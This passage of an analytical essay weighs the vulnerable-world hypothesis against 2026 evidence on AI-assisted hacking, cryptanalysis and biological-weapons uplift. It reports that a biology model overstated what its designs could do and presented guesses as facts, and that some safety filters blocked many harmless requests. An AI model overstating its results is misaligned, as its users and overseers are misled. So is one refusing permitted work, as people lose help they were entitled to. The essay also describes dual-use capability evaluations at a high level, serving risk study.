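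Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them. So willing groups exist, but a handful of cases cannot show whether the willing share is one in a million or one in a hundred million. Among 10 million able people, the first share makes it nearly certain that at least one is willing, while the second gives a chance of about 10 per cent.

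Aum also fits the arithmetic imperfectly. Its leaders expected to survive, so they did not have to accept their own destruction. The group of people who might attempt such a thing is therefore wider than Bostrom's description of the residual suggests. No one person had to be both willing and able, either. Most members did not know about the attacks, so a few willing leaders could draw on the skills and money of many people who had never agreed to mass murder.

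AI could supply skill in a similar way, without the need to recruit anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway and argues that similar groups with AI assistance could do far more damage. This is plausible because Aum had the intent and plenty of money, and mainly lacked competence. But if it lacked tacit skill more than knowledge, an AI adviser would have helped less than one might expect.

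### Recipes for ruin and friendly worlds

Nielsen's term "recipe for ruin" is narrower and more extreme than what Bostrom describes, though Nielsen sometimes treats the two as the same. In 2025 he gave the death of over 90 per cent of humanity as an example of what such a recipe could cause, which is six times Bostrom's threshold. A recipe for ruin is also cheap and easy to make by definition, so it corresponds only to type-1. A world in which two superpowers both had reason to launch a devastating war would be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if no recipe for ruin existed.

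This makes Bostrom's hypothesis easier to satisfy. Someone who doubts that a small group could ever kill nearly everyone might still accept that new technology could cause a war that killed a billion people. Evidence that such a war is possible does little to show that a small group could kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen's argument is less convincing where it moves between the two claims.

In *Which Future?* Nielsen points out that states have good reason to maintain terrible threats to deter one another. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand so that it could launch its missiles even if its leaders were dead. A state might likewise develop a recipe for ruin without wanting to use it.

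Nielsen proposed the Friendly World Hypothesis in 2023 as an alternative to Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. In a friendly world, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He deliberately did not make the two hypotheses exact opposites, so a world where people had a one in three chance of attaining such capabilities would be neither clearly vulnerable nor clearly friendly. Nielsen thinks many enthusiasts for technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. He says this assumption was sensible when even moderate destruction was difficult, but the past century should make people doubt it.

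By 2026 he thought it was better to ask how vulnerable the world is than to ask whether the hypothesis is true, which he called "not the best framing". In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He writes that in 2026 bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources.

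This is an improvement because it allows for degrees and for change in both directions. As with fire, vulnerability depends on a society's other technologies and institutions as well as on the danger itself. Whether a disease can cause a pandemic, for example, depends partly on existing immunity. But nobody has a scale for measuring overall vulnerability, and Nielsen's three dates are informed impressions.

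### What critics say

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2025) argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom's urn is a poor model of technology because it makes invention look random, so that people can only react once a black ball is out. Since new technologies build on existing ones, he thinks researchers could map the possible paths, much like the technology trees in strategy games, and identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares this to how a car mechanic can tell which groups of parts are likely to fail without knowing every part in detail. He presents his proposals more as additions to Bostrom's policies than as criticisms of them.

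Bostrom partly anticipated this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. A map would make that easier. But the space of possible technologies is so large that a map would have many gaps, and the most surprising dangers would probably be in those gaps. A detailed map would also help anyone looking for a weapon. Nielsen says that, as a scientist, he is very tempted to try to prove that recipes for ruin exist, but he thinks scientists should resist the temptation.

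Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism helps to create the apocalyptic residual, which is therefore not a fixed group. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the argument still raises a difficulty for Bostrom's remedies. If intrusive policing stopped nine attempts out of ten but made ten times as many people willing to try, the expected number of successes would not change.

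*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more fundamental criticism. It argues that whether a technology is a black ball depends on what people have already invented. Good enough vaccines, for example, could turn a devastating biological weapon into a manageable one. If every dangerous technology has such an antidote, faster progress may be safer, because it shortens the time between the technology and its antidote. With an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent over a ten-year gap and 39 per cent over a five-year gap.

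The argument is sound if antidotes exist and progress brings them forward as much as the essay supposes, but neither is certain. Bostrom points out that for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, adequate protection may never be possible. Inventing a vaccine faster also does not mean that people can manufacture and distribute it faster by the same factor. If AI shortened the search for weapons from decades to months while defences still took years to build, the gap between weapon and defence could grow even though both arrived sooner.

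The essay also argues that a world government with the powers Bostrom describes would itself be a catastrophic risk, since states have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history. A commenter replied that this overstates what Bostrom recommends. Bostrom says that near-total surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious act could kill billions, and that the strength of the case for it depends on how probable his hypothesis is. He declines to judge whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. The essay's argument is a serious objection to one remedy, but it does not refute the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable.

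Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen thinks it very likely that AI will find recipes for ruin. He suspects that opinions on this depend heavily on people's backgrounds, since physicists and security experts have often seen simple rules produce alarming surprises and economists mostly have not. The physicists and security experts may know something relevant, or they may only be generalising from the surprises in their own fields.

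No ordinary test will settle whether a civilisation-ending disaster is nearly inevitable. As Nielsen observes, even the invention of a cheap technology that killed everyone would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. But researchers can study how many people could do a particular kind of damage, and how much AI increases that number.

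## What AI has exposed in software and encryption

Computer security offers some of the best measurements of this kind, because anyone with an attack can run it and see whether it works. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

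*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73 per cent of the time. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

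The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but the Institute could not say how the model would do against good defences. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the Institute's computing limit, so the results probably understate what an attacker with more computing power could do with it.

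### Where the hacking skill came from

Anthropic says it did not train the model to hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company did no training on security tasks, and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is plausible, because finding a flaw and repairing it both require working out what a program will do with input its author never expected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, as one would expect if a general improvement had made it better at hacking too.

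The claim rests on Anthropic's own account. Language models' training data almost certainly includes security manuals and published attacks, so the case doesn't show that a model would learn to hack if it had never read about hacking. It does suggest that a developer who wants only a better programmer will probably get a better hacker as well, which makes software a good example of Nielsen's dial.

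### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker must be able to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined these two skills separately. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

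According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete attack. The paper describes this ability as one of the main reasons for limiting the model's release.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million of free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

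The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than the earlier tools. By contrast, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as capable as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save scarce human time.

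This makes the evidence for Nielsen's argument more specific. Mythos Preview made it much easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack, which used to require rare expertise, though it may not have revealed much that a determined search with older models would have missed. If such models became widely available, more people could carry out a serious attack even if nobody discovered anything new.

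### Signatures, ciphers and lattices

Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring were in encryption libraries. The mathematics behind the code was sound, and the flaws were programming errors, which a programmer can correct with an update. A weakness in the mathematics is harder to deal with, because every correct implementation of the algorithm has it, and people may have to replace the algorithm everywhere they use it.

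A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can read it. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, the sender and the receiver share the same key. A digital signature proves who sent a message. The sender signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures are secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. A web browser checks a signature to make sure it has reached the genuine site, then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher.

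A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today and older public-key methods such as RSA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore been choosing post-quantum replacements, several of which use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of identical boxes stacked in every direction. Cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions, because some problems that are easy in two dimensions, such as finding the point nearest to a given spot, become extremely hard. They often choose lattices with extra structure, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit that structure.

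### HAWK: a hidden symmetry

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), its developers were an international team that included researchers at Leiden and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's competition for new signature schemes and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours.

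HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two descriptions belong to the same lattice and to convert one into the other. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a particular kind of symmetry, a way of moving the lattice exactly onto itself. They had not determined whether HAWK's lattice had one that anyone could find. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and used it to shorten the search for the private key.

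The expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the small version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The attack took about 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). If each operation took the same time, the previous best attack would have needed about 28,000 years on that machine.

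No product used HAWK, and HAWK-256 is a challenge version that its designers did not propose for ordinary use. The attack remains impractical against larger keys and does not work against NIST's other candidates. But HAWK would need keys twice as large for the same security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

The human contribution was small. The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Most of the researcher's advice was about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One abandoned the crucial idea too early, and another got it to work. The computing cost about $100,000. The result is good evidence that AI can replace specialist knowledge in at least one demanding field, although few people could get access to the model at the time.

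NIST's competition is meant to expose such flaws, and people find them too. Cryptographers had earlier broken another candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop, and human experts might well have found HAWK's symmetry eventually. But Nielsen's argument only requires AI to bring such discoveries forward, and here AI found in days a symmetry that two years of expert review had missed.

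### AES: a faster attack on a weaker version

AES has been a US standard since 2001, and cryptographers have studied it more than almost any other cipher. AES-128, the version with 128-bit keys, repeats a scrambling procedure for 10 rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on the seven-round version.

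The existing attack stores intermediate results in a huge table and looks them up later, which saves time but uses more memory. At one stage, the attacker has to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a kind of mathematical fingerprint that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker can skip this guessing. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model found other ways to save time, and the complete attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

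The attack is still useless in practice. The attacker must persuade the owner of the key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. The full cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked. The result matters mainly as evidence of what the model could do, because generations of specialists had already worked on this attack.

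At first the model did little work and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and over the next three days sent only three more substantive messages, mostly telling it not to settle for something easier. The model then found the crucial idea and refined the attack over a few more days. This is a clear example of a system showing a dangerous ability while doing what its user wanted. The same is true of the discovery in HAWK, whose symmetry had been there since its designers chose the lattice. Better alignment would not have prevented either discovery, and might have made the AES attack quicker to find.

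Checking the AES result took much longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it, as was the model's later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best previous attack needed about 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, whereas the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, or about a billion, and recovers a key within hours. The difficulty of checking AI's work may therefore slow academic cryptography more than it slows criminals, who care most about attacks they can run.

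### The lattice papers of November

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased research version of Claude. Rumours had circulated for the previous two weeks, including false claims on social media that AI had broken RSA. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum standards for agreeing on secret keys and for signatures (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

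The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, had seen the results before publication and called the attack "galactic", a term for algorithms that are better in theory but need far too much computation to run. Even against the standards' lowest security levels, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers, and no quantum improvement against lattices with less structure.

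The attack is still somewhat concerning because about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company, already relies on ML-KEM. Software usually combines ML-KEM with an older method that is secure against today's computers. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but does not know whether they can ever make it practical. Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

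The panel advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, to choose the highest security level their systems support, and to combine methods that depend on different mathematics. Deeper understanding can also increase confidence in encryption. The same line of research that weakened the case for structured lattices produced three results in favour of lattice cryptography, and defenders need both kinds of result.

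### Weaknesses in encryption that people use now

Two days later, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's cybersecurity agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director made a separate disclosure in a joint statement. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They assessed that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

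The NSA sounded more alarmed in its own press release, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, which the trade site Design & Reuse reprinted. The agency said the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat", and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

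The two warnings are compatible. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a future attack can expose messages sent today. Some equipment is also hard to update. For example, many devices check a signature before they run their built-in software, and changing the method of checking may require replacing the hardware.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they were among the companies. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The two companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the November lattice papers.

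The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supported this account. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have not named the affected algorithms. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, points out that the companies also haven't said whether an attack would need a quantum computer or how much it would cost.

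The remedy, NIST's post-quantum standards, replaces older public-key methods and leaves symmetric ciphers like AES in place, so the weaknesses are probably in those older methods. The evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. The agency even suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch.

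### How quickly encryption can change

Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's call for a faster transition to quantum-resistant encryption on the day it appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators of national security systems already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing rules. An executive order from June had set the dates for the rest of the federal government.

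| Who | Change | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security systems | Deadline under the NSA's existing post-quantum rules | 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates that vouch for websites | Aims to offer post-quantum certificates | Early February 2027 | BagheeraAltered |
| Google's Chrome browser | Stops trusting certificate authorities' keys of one common older type | 15 March 2027 | BagheeraAltered |
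| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare | Completes its move, previously due in 2029 | 2027 | BagheeraAltered |
| US federal agencies | Move the most important systems to post-quantum key exchange | 2030 | Matishak and Martin |
| US federal agencies | Move the most important systems to post-quantum signatures | 2031 | Matishak and Martin |
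| US federal agencies | Finish the whole transition | 2035 | Matishak and Martin |

A few technology companies have responded quickly and almost everyone else slowly, but defenders had a head start. Cryptographers had worried about quantum computers for years, so tested replacements already existed when AI exposed weaknesses in older methods. People might not be so lucky if AI exposes a weakness in something that has no replacement ready.

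Nobody has reported harm from these mathematical discoveries, and even a practical attack on a major encryption method would probably fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The discoveries are strong evidence that AI speeds up the search for dangerous knowledge, but they provide almost no evidence that such knowledge can threaten civilisation. The known finders also acted responsibly. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, a month before publication, and both companies reported the later weaknesses to the government. Both had money, expertise and reputations to protect, but another finder might have kept a working attack for its own use.

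Withholding the methods helps only until someone else finds them. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but two research groups made discoveries of this kind separately within months of each other, so a third probably could too. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Open-weight models are probably no more than a year behind the best closed ones, so the necessary ability could spread well before 2030, let alone 2035.

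## What AI has added to biological and chemical risk

Researchers have to estimate the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons from harmless substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans and ordinary laboratory tasks. A biological weapon has to work in living things, and laws and treaties limit the experiments that would show whether an AI system had helped someone make one. By contrast, someone who finds a flaw in a program can try out an attack on their own computer.

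Nielsen's argument relies heavily on biology because an infectious disease spreads by itself, so the harm can far exceed what the attacker does directly. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, and a small group could hardly make enough of them to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. AI may make chemical attacks more likely, which would be serious, but this adds little to the case that civilisation is vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have also studied chemical risk less than biological risk.

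### Advisers and designers

General-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT explain published science, draft experimental plans and help users work out why an experiment failed. Specialised models learn from molecular data instead of ordinary text, and they predict what a molecule will do or propose new ones. The best known is AlphaFold, whose database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). People increasingly use the two kinds together, because a language model can now operate a specialised model for someone who would not know how to use it. Bengio and colleagues say there is little research on how much this helps inexpert users.

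Medical research requires the same abilities that cause concern. Vaccine researchers need to know how a virus infects cells and escapes the immune system, and drug developers need to predict which molecules are poisonous so that they can avoid them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. This is a clear example of Nielsen's dial. The result was only a list of predictions, and nobody made the molecules.

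Developers have found it hard to separate beneficial from harmful uses of biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with filters on biology, then cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent in August because the filters were blocking too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which people also rely on to develop vaccines and test the safety of drugs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model without Fable's strong biology safeguards.

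Specialised models have far fewer restrictions. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. In another study they cite, 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools were judged to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools.

The most striking result from a specialised model came in September 2025, when researchers reported that a model trained on genetic sequences had generated complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the work in 2026, and Bengio and colleagues call it the first AI design of a whole genome. The blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in these viruses, thinks the word "novel" is too generous. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote compares the model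 to one that has studied many copies of a famous poem and recites it with some changes. Eukaryote still wants such research to stop, and Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, reports that the research is outpacing regulation. The result shows that AI can produce a working variant of a simple virus. It is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same for viruses that infect people, which are often more complicated and which nobody could responsibly test in the same way.

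### Tests against expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments and how to fix them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise, while the best model in the original study, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent. The model did better than 94 per cent of the experts.

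The experts' low score reflects the strict marking more than their ability. An answer counts only if it selects exactly the true statements from a list of 4 to 10, so someone guessing at random would be right once in 16 tries on the shortest lists and once in 1,024 on the longest. Later models have done better still. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in April 2026, but its successors in June and September scored about the same, so the test may no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

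Some tests now require models to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with software engineering, leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate check, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then successfully carried out a routine genetic-engineering procedure. These results are good evidence that models have expert knowledge, but they do not show whether a non-expert can use it.

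### What novices can do at a computer

Early trials found little evidence that AI adds to this risk. In OpenAI's trial with 100 participants, access to GPT-4 produced at most a slight improvement over the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The US research organisation RAND compared 15 groups that wrote attack plans with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. More capable models have helped participants more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that participants in a 2025 trial by Anthropic scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

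*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. The study gave 57 novices biology problems that needed only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not mean that the novices had become better biologists.

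More worryingly, Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, and that the models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help. The second finding suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models. If people learn to leave more of the work to AI systems, the gain from using AI could grow even without better models.

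Not every recent trial has found a gain. In a trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But it also reports that the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and the results were not statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

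### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit, with funding from a foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus, using harmless materials. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading language models with their safety filters switched off. The others could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

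The trial's main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Those surveyed and the researchers who planned the trial both expected AI to more than double the success rate.

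| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The observed rates work out to five people succeeding without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the confidence interval is wide: AI could have done anything between cutting the success rate to about a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

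Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit in the separate tasks. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The average gain was about 1.4 times in a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, though the result was also consistent with no gain. The analysts chose that model after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

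*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice was partly to blame for their failures. Many people had taken the trial as proof that the real obstacle is manual skill. But one task began with choosing components and a procedure, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having asked for the right components, but many had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent rather than 21 per cent.

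Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice might not have been enough for the other participants to succeed, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But part of the barrier the trial measured was a weakness of mid-2025 models, and that part is probably already smaller.

### Skill, materials, testing and organisation

A model can score high on a test and still have little ability to do harm, because the test leaves out most of the work that doing harm requires. How much protection this gives depends on the part of the work.

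People disagree most about the role of skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills.

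Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them. Over half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, and a long procedure can fail at any step. If a procedure has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is only about 11 per cent. Jia and colleagues also point to the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that they say the United States awarded in 2022. This figure is evidence that many trained people exist, but it is weaker evidence that an untrained person could manage alone, because those graduates had teachers and working laboratories.

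Obtaining materials and equipment is a separate obstacle, which Hong and colleagues removed by supplying a fully equipped laboratory. Someone acting in secret would have to obtain them without attracting attention, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA are meant to make that harder. AI could help plan this but could not supply the materials. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how much these barriers still protect people.

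An attacker also has to test any new design. AI-generated designs often fail, and a drug company finds out which ones work through open experiments and eventually clinical trials. A terrorist group cannot test openly and might not learn that its weapon was useless until it tried to use it. States can test more easily, so the need for testing is less of a barrier to them. A secret group also has to coordinate many kinds of work without outside help, which was probably one of Aum Shinrikyo's problems.

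### How developers and governments judge the risk

Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable, publishes the most detailed assessments and uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, produce known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

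In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it was hard to be sure. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

The strongest evidence for concern came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all the teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. However, with only six teams, luck could easily have produced the ranking,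 and no team worked without AI to check the graders' estimate. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

Exercises on actual weapons gave more mixed results. In June, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons somewhat higher than its help with biological ones, but it could not solve the chemical plans' problems with physics and large-scale production. In September, Anthropic again judged that its newest model fell short of the higher threshold. Reviewers found that this model rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its designs could do and sometimes presented guesses as facts. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught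 these errors more often, while others carried them into their plans.

MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, objects that the September judgement depends mainly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it the lowest possible score. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the more alarming June results. Anthropic also sells the models it assesses, although it has restricted them on evidence it admits is inconclusive.

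The British government takes a similar view. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that the AI Security Institute found that models were better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design from start to finish.

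Bengio and colleagues reached much the same judgement in February. They found that AI systems match or exceed experts on many relevant tests, and that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But they noted substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real risk, given the material barriers. Hong and colleagues' trial, published later that month, reduced that uncertainty for one generation of models and one kind of user.

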